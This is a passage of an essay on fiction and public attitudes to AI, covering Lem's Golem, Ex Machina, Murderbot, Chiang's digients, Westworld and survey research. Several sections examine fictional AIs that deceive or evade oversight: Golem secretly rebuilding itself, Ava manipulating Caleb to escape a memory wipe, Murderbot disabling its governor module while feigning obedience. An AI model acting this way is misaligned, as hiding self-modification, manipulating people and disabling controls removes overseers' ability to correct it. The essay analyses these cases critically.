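Creve says that humanity is in no danger of a takeover by such machines because Golem doesn't care about power. Its restraint is inherent in the sense that it has no desire for power that it must hold back. Golem refuses to plan nuclear attacks, but not out of pity for the victims, and it might be equally uninterested in preventing an attack.

Indifference is also less safe than Creve thinks. A very curious machine could seek more electricity and computers, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts, and people might be using both. Golem gets what it needs from an institute, and nobody in the lectures asks what it would do if the supply ran short. Golem also rebuilt itself for a long time without telling anyone. When a congressional committee asks about this, Golem replies that Daedalus didn't tell King Minos everything about feathers and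 wax either. A second, anonymous introduction, written from the government's side, criticizes this secrecy. Creve thinks that trying to make Golem a slave of the Pentagon was much worse. He may be right, but a machine that can hide changes to itself could also hide a change in its goals.

Golem eventually leaves the human world for reasons that Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* calls inexplicable. Banks's AIs without bias also leave. This is convenient for both Lem and Banks, because neither has to say what such a mind would do if it stayed.

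### Do Japanese stories trust robots?

People often say that Japanese stories portray robots as trustworthy and Western ones portray them as dangerous. On the Japanese side, the online magazine Reactor argues that manga and anime have shown "the brighter side of technology" for years, with robots as colleagues, friends and family. The usual explanations are the Shinto idea that objects can have spirits, factories that brought in robots without dismissing workers, and the influence of Atom, known in English as Astro Boy.

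Anyone can make Japanese or Western fiction about artificial minds look friendly or frightening by choosing the right examples. Atom is a friendly robot, but he lives among people who sell robots and pass humiliating laws about them, and *Pluto* is full of robots who kill. Western fiction has friendly machines too, such as Asimov's nursemaid Robbie and Banks's Minds, while Golem inspires neither much trust nor much fear.

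Surveys don't support a simple contrast between the populations either. Researchers have mostly used the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which has 14 questions about interacting with robots, their influence on society and the emotions they evoke. In *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005) gave it to Dutch, Chinese and Japanese participants and found the Japanese significantly more worried about robots' effect on society. The researchers suggest that people with more exposure to robots may know more about what robots can and can't do.

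A second study, *Cultural differences in attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005), compared six nationalities. Americans were the least negative about robots and Mexicans the most, and the Japanese were not especially positive. Americans were again the most positive in a larger survey by the same group, which had 467 participants from seven countries. But the researchers recruited about half of the participants through online communities for Sony's robot dog Aibo, whose members presumably like robots more than most people in their countries do.

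The scale may be part of the problem, because its designers developed it with Japanese samples, and a translated question can mean something different elsewhere. Studies using other methods have sometimes found that Western participants feel more threatened by robots than Japanese participants do. Two later experiments, with 669 Japanese and Dutch participants in total, used both a questionnaire and a test of automatic associations. The Japanese participants gave more positive answers to the questionnaire, but the test showed no difference between the countries. So any difference is small enough for the choice of method to hide or reverse it. None of these surveys included questions about stories, so they can't show that Atom made anyone like robots.

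In *Imagining AI*, Cave and Dihal (2023) collect essays on how different cultures have pictured intelligent machines, partly because Hollywood dominates the subject in English. The essays cover subjects from Satyajit Ray's Bengali robot stories to Indigenous ideas of AI. In one chapter, Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White discuss engineers in Japan who build robots "with heart", and treat cultural difference as a political matter. This is a useful caution because companies and governments can gain from saying that their country has a special affection for robots.

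An old Chinese tale further complicates the contrast between Japan and the West. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist collection, the craftsman Yan Shi shows King Mu a mechanical performer, which winks at the king's concubines. The furious king wants to execute Yan Shi, who quickly takes the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood and glue. When the king removes its heart, it can't speak. The tale gives no reason why a machine made to sing and dance would flirt.

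In Wei Yahua's story "Conjugal Happiness in the Arms of Morpheus" (1981), a man marries a robot who obeys his every order, even one that destroys his own research. He ends up wanting a divorce, and would have been better off with a wife who sometimes refused him.

In Xia Jia's "Tongtong's Summer" (2014), a family gets a robot called Ah Fu to look after an injured grandfather. The girl, Tongtong, discovers that a young man operates it remotely. The patience Ah Fu shows is the operator's, so the family has to decide whether to trust him rather than the machine.

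## Ava, Murderbot and Chiang's digients: machines that choose for themselves

Ah Fu was patient because a young man was working its controls. In three more recent stories, the machines make their own, very different choices. Ava, the android in Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), helps to kill her maker and leaves another man locked inside. Murderbot, the security robot in Martha Wells's novellas, watches television and goes back to work. Marco, a digital pet in a novella by Ted Chiang, offers to let a company change what he enjoys.

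### What Nathan's test rewarded

Nathan Bateman, who owns the search engine Blue Book, builds Ava in a remote house and keeps her in a glass-walled apartment. He invites Caleb Smith, one of his programmers, to spend a week there and judge whether she is conscious. Caleb falls for her and learns that Nathan plans to wipe her memory, so he reprograms the doors to let her out.

Scientific American describes a memory wipe as Ava's penalty for failing the test. But in the dialogue reproduced in Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*, Nathan is planning her successor before Caleb gives a verdict, and he says that reusing an old model means losing its memories. Ava therefore has to escape, because passing the test wouldn't save her.

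Nathan then tells Caleb that the real test was whether Ava could escape. She was "a rat in a maze", and her one way out was to use self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality and empathy to get Caleb to help her. Nathan had picked Caleb based on his internet searches, which showed a decent young man with no family and no girlfriend.

Empathy is on that list, but the test required only skill at reading people. Ava sees from Caleb's face that he is attracted to her, and she can tell when he lies. She would have passed whether she loved him or faked it, and Nathan knows this, since he himself suggests that she is pretending. If she had been too honest to use Caleb, she would have stayed in her room until Nathan erased her. The test also ended once she got out, so Nathan could not learn from it how she would treat Caleb when she no longer needed him.

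Ava treats Caleb badly. After Nathan dies, she asks Caleb to stay where he is, covers herself in skin taken from older androids, and walks out while he shouts behind a locked door. She may be taking a precaution, since he could tell people what she is, or she may not care what happens to him.

Alex Garland doesn't think Ava is heartless. In Popular Science's *Writer/Director Alex Garland Discusses His Latest AI-Inspired Film ‘Ex Machina’*, he describes her as an imprisoned creature who has to do what will free her and feels closer to other machines than to the two men. He told Awards Daily that she is the hero and the other characters give her reason not to trust them fully. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, instead groups the film with *The Terminator* and others as possible cautionary tales about AI surpassing human intelligence.

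Garland's reading justifies Ava's escape but not her leaving Caleb, who had risked a lot to free her. In Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending* (2020), he adds that Ava may have empathy for Kyoko, Nathan's android servant, even if she has none for Caleb. There is little evidence for that either. After Kyoko stabs Nathan, he disables her with a blow to the face. Ava glances at Kyoko's body on the way out and doesn't try to repair her.

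The film gives better evidence of what Ava wants for its own sake. When Caleb asks where she would go if she could leave, she chooses a busy traffic intersection, because it would give her a changing view of human life. At the end of the film she is standing at one. She has nobody left to deceive by then, so that wish, at least, was probably genuine. She had to escape to fulfil it, and she used Caleb to do so.

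### Murderbot goes back to work

The narrator of *All Systems Red* (Wells, 2017) is a SecUnit, a partly organic robot that a company rents out to guard survey teams. A device called a governor module punishes SecUnits that disobey. Wells explains in *Exclusive Interview* that people expect a SecUnit with free will to start killing at once. The narrator, which privately calls itself Murderbot, has secretly hacked its module and could have become a mass murderer. Instead, it discovered the entertainment channels, and in the four years since it has gone through nearly 35,000 hours of serials, books and music.

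The Frumious Consortium's *All Systems Red by Martha Wells* (2021) compares a SecUnit's governor module to a corporate version of Asimov's Laws. But Asimov's robots usually can't bring themselves to break the Laws, while a SecUnit can disobey and be punished for it. The module is an external constraint that works by threat, just as fear of the scrapyard might keep a robot from stealing.

If the company found out that Murderbot had hacked the module, it would destroy the organic parts and strip the rest for spares. Murderbot therefore has to pass for an obedient unit, so its good conduct could be an act.

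The first chapter makes that hard to believe. A creature bursts out of a crater and seizes a scientist, Dr Bharadwaj. Murderbot drags her out of its mouth and climbs in, firing. Her colleague Volescu is too shocked to move, so Murderbot opens its helmet to show him a human face, although this exposes its head to another bite, and talks him up the slope. When it watches the recording later, it is amazed to find that it asked him whether he had children. If it had been putting on an act, it would normally have known what it was doing. The scientists also notice its kindness, which works against the disguise. When the team's leader, Dr Mensah, comes to Murderbot's cubicle to ask about its injuries, she tells it that the others were very impressed.

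A working governor module would sometimes have made Murderbot a worse guard. When Murderbot yells at another scientist, Ratthi, to stop him from running back for some equipment, the module could have punished it for being disrespectful. Murderbot says some earlier clients would have told it to set the bleeding woman down and fetch the equipment itself.

Murderbot took its name from a massacre at a mine, where it killed 57 people. The company wiped most of Murderbot's memory of the event. Murderbot believes that the module meant to make it safe malfunctioned, and that it hacked the replacement so that it would never kill like that again. In *Artificial Condition* (Wells, 2018), it returns to the mine and learns that malicious code caused the attack.

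That wish could have several origins. The company made SecUnits to protect people, and the habit might survive without the threat of punishment. The serials may also have shaped the wish. When Murderbot hears itself comforting Volescu, it wonders whether it has been watching too much media. The scientists are also unusually kind, and most of them decide to trust Murderbot when they discover the hack. But it had been guarding less considerate clients for years, so gratitude can't be the whole explanation.

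At the end of the book, Mensah buys Murderbot and offers it a home, but it slips away on a cargo ship because it doesn't want anybody, even a friend, to decide what it wants. The television series *Murderbot* (2025) makes the character's identity depend more on experience. In the last episode, the company wipes Murderbot's memory and puts it back to work, and it becomes itself again only after Gurathin, the scientist who trusted it least, recovers its memories.

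### Bringing up a digient

Murderbot picked up some of its values by accident, but in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010), people try to raise artificial minds on purpose. The company Blue Gamma sells talking pets called *digients*, which live in a virtual world called Data Earth. They start out knowing almost nothing, and trainers such as Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, teach them with praise, head scratches and virtual food. Each digient's "reward map" determines what it enjoys.

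Blue Gamma chooses the digients' temperaments in advance. It wants pets that owners won't have to dominate, so its developers try to reduce hierarchical behaviour. When a digient seems particularly resentful, Ana flags it, and the company leaves its genome out of the next generation. Blue Gamma tries to breed out the resentment that drove Frankenstein's creature and AM to turn on people, but it does so because customers wouldn't like resentful pets.

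Blue Gamma also edits the digients' experience. Just before the launch, a lion cub named Lolly bumps into a bridge and swears, having picked up the word from a trainer. The company can't sell a pet that swears, so it restores all the digients from earlier copies, which erases three days of their lives, including the first time they rolled down a hill.

The company closes. Ana keeps a digient named Jax, and Derek Brooks, who designed the avatars, keeps Marco and Polo. Over the years the digients develop hobbies, opinions and a sense of humour. Ana comes to think that experience is "the only teacher", and that it takes twenty years to teach the common sense people get from twenty years in the world.

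### Can Marco consent?

The digients end up in a nearly empty private copy of Data Earth, and their owners can't afford to move them to the newer platform where everyone else has gone. Binary Desire, a maker of sex dolls, offers to pay for the move in return for the right to copy them. The company would give the copies sexual desires, train them for at least two years, and then adjust each one until it loved a particular customer. Fantasy Literature's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects by Ted Chiang* raises the question of whether the digients' enjoyment would excuse their exploitation.

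Petersen defended willing servants partly by arguing that a robot built to love laundry has no earlier life to lose. A copy of Marco would have an earlier life, and if anything could make it acceptable to change him, it would be his own agreement.

Ana's first objection is that the company would give the digients no choice about what they enjoy. Jennifer Chase, who presents the offer, replies that people don't choose this either. As a little girl she had no interest in kissing boys, and growing up changed that whether she liked it or not. This is a good answer to the claim that every unchosen desire is coerced, but nobody adjusts a teenager's desires to suit one customer, as the company would adjust the digients'. Ana makes this point better later on the owners' forum, where she writes that people who can keep tweaking a digient never have to accommodate his preferences, so there is no give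 and take and no real relationship.

Marco tells Derek that he likes everything he does now because Blue Gamma made him that way. If that wasn't wrong, he argues, it can't be wrong for another company to change his likes, provided he agrees beforehand. Derek replies that Blue Gamma made Marco like food but didn't decide which food. Marco doesn't think this is very different. He is right that both companies shape desires, but Blue Gamma left him room to develop tastes that might annoy his owner, while Binary Desire would keep adjusting him until nothing about the customer put him off.

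Marco doesn't want to edit his own reward map, because he might make a mistake that left him unable to fix it, but he thinks it would be safe to let Binary Desire do it. The company's engineers may be less likely to make such a mistake, but if they did, Marco might be no more able to notice it. Williamson's Sledge, for example, noticed nothing wrong after his surgery and woke perfectly content.

Ana says she would accept such a decision from Jax if he based it on experience, by which she means having already had a romance and a job. Her condition reflects more than prejudice against digients. She doesn't think anyone can object when an adult decides to use InstantRapport, a drug patch that makes the wearer fond of a particular person, and she is considering a job that would require her to wear one.

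Her condition is very hard for a digient to meet, though. Marco can't fall in love in an empty world, and he can't find out what sexual desires are like until he has them, so somebody would have to alter him before he was qualified to consent to it.

Humans face a milder version of this problem. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that a person deciding whether to have a first child can't know what parenthood will be like, and that it may change what she cares about. People make such decisions anyway, and others respect them. If inexperience alone invalidated Marco's consent, it would seem to invalidate those decisions too.

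A stronger objection comes from something Chase mentions in passing. A digient may take months to fall in love, and during that time the company will restore him to earlier checkpoints and try different adjustments until the bond holds. If a copy of Marco changes his mind in the third month, the company can treat this as a failed adjustment and restore an earlier version. He can never effectively withdraw, because each copy that tries to is deleted, and the one that remains remembers only having agreed. The company could therefore meet the contract's guarantee that all the sex will be noncoercive by deleting every refusal.

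The Marco who says yes won't have to live with the result either, because Derek will send the company a snapshot of him to alter. The original Marco will stay at home and hopes to become a corporation, which would make him a legal person.

Derek signs. He thinks that Marco may understand being a digient better than he does, and that it may be disrespectful to hold Marco to human standards of maturity. This is the best case for accepting Marco's decision, but Derek also has another reason. If he refuses, Ana will probably take the job that requires the patch, and he cares about her more than he cares about Marco.

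### Following a script willingly

Marco's remark about where his likes came from applies to every designed mind. Frankfurt thought that the origin of a desire didn't matter. He held that a person, unlike a wanton, cares which of his desires moves him. Marco counts as a person by that standard, since he tells Derek that he doesn't want to edit his desires but wants to be free to.

Ava could be a very clever wanton. She wants to get out and to see people, but the film never shows her preferring to act on one desire over another. Murderbot is harder to place, because it claims not to care about its clients and then nearly dies for them. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huckleberry Finn deserves credit for helping an enslaved man escape, even though he believes that this is wrong, because he is responding to the man's humanity. Murderbot seems to deserve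 credit in the same way.

IAI's *Maeve's dilemma in Westworld* applies Frankfurt's distinction to the television series *Westworld* (2016–2022), set in a theme park where paying guests do as they please to androids called hosts. Ordinary desires are easy to script. Maeve, who runs the brothel, wants to seduce customers because a programmer decided that she should. She discovers that she is an android, gets two technicians to raise her intelligence, and plans an escape. In the final episode of the first season, she learns that somebody programmed the escape too. She boards the train out of the park anyway, then gets off to look for the girl who was her daughter in an earlier role.

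Jonathan Nolan, one of the creators, called this "really the first decision she's ever made", according to Screenfice. GamesRadar's *The Westworld showrunners reveal which host showed free will first* also describes her as refusing her escape narrative. The Society Pages' *Spoilers* instead lists the programmed escape among the season's signs that choice is an illusion.

Nolan's standard is stricter than Frankfurt's. Maeve wanted to escape and wholeheartedly approved of wanting it, so on Frankfurt's account she was already acting of her own free will while she followed the script. Her decision to get off the train also depends on her programming, because a writer gave her the daughter. The main difference is that, if Nolan is right, nobody planned that decision for her.

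### From Maeve to everybody

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom thinks cases like Maeve's count against compatibilism. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), revised in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), he describes four versions of a murder. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He acts in character, has no objection to the desire that moves him, and can consider moral reasons, so he meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. Several guards die during Maeve's escape, and the same four steps can test whether she is to blame for their deaths. Of the four versions of her case, only the second resembles the series.

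| Case | Plum | Maeve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists press a button that makes him more selfish just before he decides | A technician strengthens her wish to escape just before she decides |
| 2 | Scientists programmed him at the start of his life to be selfish | Somebody wrote the escape into her program beforehand |
| 3 | His community trained him strictly to be selfish | Other hosts brought her up to put escape before people's lives |
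| 4 | Ordinary causes made him selfish, and nobody planned it | Ordinary causes gave her the wish, and nobody planned it |

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't to blame in the first case. The same goes for the second and third, because it shouldn't matter whether the scientists interfered a moment ago or decades ago, or whether they used technology or strict teaching. The fourth case differs only in that nobody intended the result, so Plum isn't to blame there either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did in all four cases. If so, nobody deserves blame in a world where such causes determine everything people do.

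Nathan argues similarly in *Ex Machina*. When Caleb asks whether he programmed Ava to like him, Nathan answers that Caleb was programmed too, "by nature or nurture, or both."

Alfred Mele's version is closer to the case of a manufactured machine, because nobody interferes after the beginning. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), a goddess named Diana assembles a fertilised egg in a world where everything has prior causes. She knows that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a certain thing thirty years later, and she wants him to do it. Ernie grows up normally and thinks his decisions through. The argument then has three steps:

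1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't responsible for what he does.
2. In these respects, there is no important difference between Ernie and anyone who grows from an ordinary fertilised egg in such a world.
3. So nobody in such a world acts freely or is responsible.

Mele himself is undecided about the conclusion, partly because he isn't certain of the first step.

The makers in these stories know much less than Diana. Oscar Isaac, who plays Nathan, says in SlashFilm's *Alex Garland And Oscar Isaac Explain And Dissect The Ending* that Nathan knew Ava was manipulating Caleb but didn't anticipate how completely she would convince him. But if Mele's second step is right, Nathan's poor planning doesn't make Ava any freer, because having a planner makes no important difference to whether someone acts freely.

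### What compatibilists reply

Some compatibilists look for a difference between the cases. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that direct manipulation changes the process behind a decision so much that the person isn't exercising intentional agency at all. If so, Plum doesn't really act in the first case, and his innocence there has no bearing on people who do act. This reply works best against the button case and is harder to use against a script written long before or against Ernie, who does all his own thinking for thirty years.

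Another possible difference is whether a change bypassed the person's ability to judge it. In an earlier book, *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele describes Ann, a philosopher devoted to her work through her own choices, and Beth, her more easygoing colleague. Their dean has Beth brainwashed overnight so that her values match Ann's. Mele thinks Beth's devotion isn't autonomous, although the two women now want the same things. This test would distinguish Ana's many years of teaching Jax from what Binary Desire would do to a grown Marco. It can't settle the case of a machine's first desires, because a mind that doesn't yet exist has no judgment to bypass.

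Michael McKenna takes a harder line in a 2008 reply to Pereboom. He starts from the fourth case, which is ordinary life if everything has prior causes. Someone who isn't sure that ordinary people are blameless can work back from there to the first case, with the button. If no step makes a difference, she should still be unsure when she gets there, and Plum may be responsible even in that case. Pereboom answers that the button only makes obvious the kind of causes people usually overlook.

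Viewers of *Westworld* will probably find McKenna's position easier to accept than readers of a thought experiment will. After watching Maeve threaten, bargain and hesitate for ten episodes, it feels natural to them to hold her responsible. In a thought experiment, a woman described in two sentences, along with the technician who programmed her, seems like a puppet. Neither reaction is completely reliable, because viewers may forget the programmer during a long story, and readers of a short one may overlook the character's own thinking.

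Whichever side is right, the same conclusion applies to machines and people if nobody interferes with them later. If the arguments succeed, Maeve isn't to blame for the guards' deaths, but neither is any human killer in a fully caused world. If they fail, having a maker is no excuse by itself. The same reasoning applies to Marco's consent. If he couldn't agree to anything because a company gave him his first desires, he couldn't agree to become a corporation either, which is what Ana wants for Jax. Her objections to the tweaking and the rollbacks are a better case against the contract.

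### Does usefulness bring the power to refuse?

Kanta Dihal, who wrote *The automaton chronicles* with Stephen Cave, argues in a Cambridge lecture that people's hopes for intelligent machines lead them to imagine machines with humanlike qualities, which make the machines unpredictable. To do what people hope for, a machine needs a kind of autonomy that also lets it refuse.

Murderbot tells Mensah that its job includes ignoring the automated systems when they make mistakes, and thinks that this is why people need SecUnits. A guard that can recognize the medical system's mistakes can also recognize a client's. The company evidently expects that ability to cause trouble, since it fits every SecUnit with a device that punishes disobedience.

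But a machine that can refuse may not want to. Murderbot ignores the module's commands during the rescue and does what its clients would have hoped for. It could abandon them, and later in the series it does leave people who want it to stay, but it keeps going back for anyone in danger. If Dihal is right, such a machine could disappoint its makers. Whether it will depends on what it cares about, which judgment alone doesn't determine.

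In Chiang's novella, Ana offers the digients to Exponential Appliances, a company that hopes to create a superhuman intelligence. Its representatives turn her down because they want "superintelligent products", and Jax thinks of himself as a person. Ana believes nobody can give them such a product, because the years of experience that gave Jax judgment and creativity also gave him a will of his own. Binary Desire has a similar problem. It wants genuinely enthusiastic partners, so it can't just order the digients to obey, and it plans to adjust them until they no longer want to refuse.

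One digient in the story, Andro, doesn't fit the argument so well. He belongs to a different breed, Sophonce, which concentrates obsessively on its tasks. After several years of training, his owner produces a version that will work for anyone, and sells hundreds of thousands of copies as personal assistants. So people can apparently have a capable assistant without giving it much inclination to refuse. But they seem to lose their affection for it. Sophonce digients are so hard to like that Polytope, the company that hopes to breed the next Andro, requires its trainers to wear InstantRapport patches so that they can feel any affection for them.

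## What these stories do to public expectations

Critics of science fiction often complain that popular films like *The Terminator* have given the public the wrong idea about AI. That complaint combines three claims: that fiction favours certain portrayals of artificial minds, that audiences absorb them, and that what audiences absorb changes what voters, engineers or officials decide. Fiction could favour certain portrayals without audiences absorbing them, since people can enjoy a film about a murderous computer without thinking any worse of real ones. Audiences could also absorb a fear of AI that never affects what anyone does.

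### Which portrayals are common

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted their themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity, and they hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will stop needing each other, and they hope AI will give them power over others but fear it will turn against them.

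Control links each hope to its fear. Colossus is an example of the last pair, because the government that built it for power over its enemies can't switch it off. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, describes a separate analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles. The researcher also found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

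These categories don't show how friendly or hostile the typical machine is. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. With seven specialists from a Japanese association of science fiction writers, they chose 115 AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. Two experts scored each AI on features such as consciousness, language and friendliness to humans. A cluster analysis, which groups items with similar scores, then produced four types of AI.

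| Type | Number | Typical features | Example | Average friendliness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Conscious, talks well, looks human | Atom | 0.84 |
| Buddy | 26 | Conscious, but has the form of a vehicle or tool | HAL 9000 | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Works through a network and can do many things | Skynet | 0.82 |
| Machine | 18 | Does one job, with little language or awareness | The Robot Mother in Maurice Hugi's "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.58 |

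The 115 AIs have an average friendliness of about 0.73, so most of them get on fairly well with people. Even the type that includes Skynet scores 0.82. But the specialists chose works for their variety, influence and originality. Nearly all the works are Japanese or American, and 93 of the AIs first appeared in novels and only seven in films. A short story counts as much as a film that hundreds of millions of people have seen, so hostile machines could still dominate what most audiences watch.

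Fiction can mislead people about AI without being hostile to it. The designer Chris Noessel compared screen stories with the concerns of AI professionals and summarises the results in *Untold AI video* (2020). He listed what viewers might conclude about AI from films and television series going back to *Metropolis* (1927), then checked those conclusions against the recommendations in published manifestos on AI. He found 29 recommendations that no film or series illustrated, and 12 conclusions that matched nothing in the manifestos.

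In *Untold AI*, on the blog Sci-fi Interfaces, Chris Noessel goes through 12 ideas about AI in science fiction. They include the idea that AI is simply evil, which he found mostly between 1965 and 1985, and the idea that a machine can suddenly develop feelings by accident. The one he considers worst is that any AI will learn to value life because humans are so lovable, a popular version of the belief that a clever enough mind will turn out kind. Noessel thinks programmers will have to put human values in from the start. That is a little too strict. The digients Ana raises in Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* learn some of their values from people, though they can do so only because Blue Gamma, the company that made them, designed them to enjoy company.

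Noessel also ranked the films and series. Each got a point for every conclusion that matched a recommendation and lost five for every myth, and he multiplied the total by the critics' rating. *Person of Interest*, a series about two rival surveillance computers, came first, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* third and *2001* fourth. *The Terminator*, the film that people most often blame for misleading the public, came eighth, which puts it among the ten he found closest to what professionals worry about. He credits it with showing that people would have been safer if they could have shut Skynet down, or if its goals had included human welfare.

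His method depends on his own judgment of what each show implies, and he helped write one of the manifestos. A topic can also be important even if the manifestos leave it out. He dismissed stories about the legal status of AI because machines of that kind seemed a long way off, while Schwitzgebel and Garza thought philosophers should work out what people would owe such machines before anybody built one.

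### What the British public had heard

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 members of the British public online about the eight hopes and fears, and weighted the answers to represent the population. The 85% who had heard of AI said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. They answered the last two questions on scales from 1 to 10. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned, and scores of 8 to 10 count as excited or as thinking the idea likely.

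| AI might… | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| replace humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| provide smarter weapons for our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
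| make us prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Only two of the ideas excited more people than they worried. Even the perfect friend, which the researchers had intended as a hopeful idea, worried nearly three times as many people as it excited.

Across the eight rows, the correlation between having heard of an idea and being concerned about it is about 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A stronger correlation might be expected if stories caused these worries. Half the respondents worried that people would prefer AI to human company, though only a fifth had heard anyone suggest it, so many apparently didn't get the worry from a story.

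However, having heard of an idea correlates with thinking it likely, at about 0.82, though eight rows are too few for a precise figure. People may come to believe what they often hear, or journalists and novelists may write more about things that already seem plausible. A correlation of this kind can't show which explanation is right.

The survey also can't separate fiction from news or gossip, because the question about familiarity covered all three. The statement about powerful computers doesn't mention a revolt, so someone could agree with it while thinking of a bank's computer that refuses loans.

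When Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, 622 answered and a quarter of them mentioned robots. Films may be partly responsible, since they usually give AI a body, but robotics and AI also overlap in real life. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, which the researchers say is too few to support a conclusion. Six of those named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title repeats words from the question, and two named *The Terminator*. Fiction may have influenced more than 14 of the respondents, since people often forget where an idea came from.

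People with less education and income were less likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than humans (39%, against 47% of the rest). This surprised the researchers. Tabloid newspapers often illustrate stories about AI with a terminator, and if those pictures were spreading the idea, this group should probably have been more likely to have heard it.

### Reminding people about killer robots

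An experiment can test what changes people's answers in a way an ordinary survey can't, because researchers randomly assign people different versions of a question. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe one on the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and tested whether calling them "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons. They also asked everyone which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards.

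Neither the name nor the reminder about films made a significant difference. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The most devoted fans were even more opposed when the questions about films came first.

Young and Carpenter didn't choose who watched science fiction, so fans may oppose the weapons for some other reason, such as having thought more about technology. The result from the reminder is better evidence that thinking about films can change a fan's answers, at least for a few minutes, because the researchers controlled who received it. But that result comes from a small group within the sample, where chance differences are more common.

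The lack of an effect in the whole sample isn't conclusive either. If opinion is evenly split, a comparison between two groups of 500 has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the researchers could have missed a three-point shift caused by the reminder. A large effect on the general public still looks unlikely.

Carpenter had found in an earlier survey that the label made no difference, and concluded that people fear killer robots because the robots are frightening, whatever campaigners call them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz replied, in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that the context of a question matters, because support rises when researchers present the weapons as more necessary. The two findings are compatible, since people have a reason to reconsider when they are told a weapon is necessary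 but learn nothing new about it from a nickname.

Other surveys have found a link in the opposite direction. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer et al., 2022) found that Americans who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI. Perhaps the films make AI exciting even when they are frightening, or perhaps people who like technology watch more of them. Either way, the finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that science fiction simply turns its audience against AI.

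### One chatbot with three descriptions

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's expectations change their experience of a real system. Before 310 participants talked to a chatbot meant to support mental health, the researchers told some that it had caring motives, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. People who believed the chatbot cared about them found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. Participants' beliefs made more difference when the chatbot was sophisticated.

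About 88% of participants who were told the chatbot was caring came to see it that way, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative did. More people would probably have believed the second description if decades of films had taught them to expect the worst from machines.

The researchers assigned the descriptions at random but couldn't control who believed them. Trusting people may have been more willing to believe the kind description and to rate the chatbot highly, so personality may explain part of the difference between believers and others. Unlike fiction, the descriptions also came from the people running the study, just before the conversation, and were about that particular chatbot. A film that someone saw ten years ago, about a machine that doesn't exist, would probably have less influence.

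Arizona State University, which employs one of the study's authors, covered the study in an article titled *Friend or foe?* (2023). The article opens by suggesting that people who want a good experience with AI should keep telling themselves it is their friend. This advice is risky because the kind description raised people's trust without changing the chatbot, and it might also raise their trust in a chatbot that really was manipulative.

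Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* also concludes from the experiment that people who expect a hostile chatbot may write to it in a hostile way, and that it may then reply in kind. Stories could affect how a machine behaves in this way, although language models also learn from such stories directly during training.

### What newer studies add

By 2025 many people could compare what they had heard about AI with their own experience of it. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed many American adults and found that their concerns varied with whether they had used a language model such as ChatGPT. Concern also varied with gender, trust in science and support for the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a new technology until there is good evidence it is safe. People who were already worried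 may have avoided chatbots, so the survey doesn't show that using one changes people's minds.

*Conditional Values* (2026) compares attitudes in many countries. The most consistent predictor of a favourable view of AI was a general belief that science and technology are beneficial. A statistical model's AUC is the chance that it will correctly pick out the more favourable of two people with different views. Removing the question about science lowered the AUC by about two percentage points, more than removing any other question did. The drop is small because other questions in the survey carry some of the same information.

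Neither study treats fiction as a main explanation, so they make it look less important than the complaint about *The Terminator* suggests. But they don't rule out its influence. A person's optimism about science may come partly from watching *Star Trek* as a child, and a survey that measures only the optimism would miss this.

A better test would measure people's opinions before and after showing them stories. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses this design with articles. Participants answer questions about AI, read articles about either language models or recommendation systems, and then answer again. The researchers can see whether describing a system as if it were a person changes readers' views, and whether readers start to use such language themselves. The same procedure would work with scenes from *Ex Machina*.

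### Engineers, newspapers and presidents

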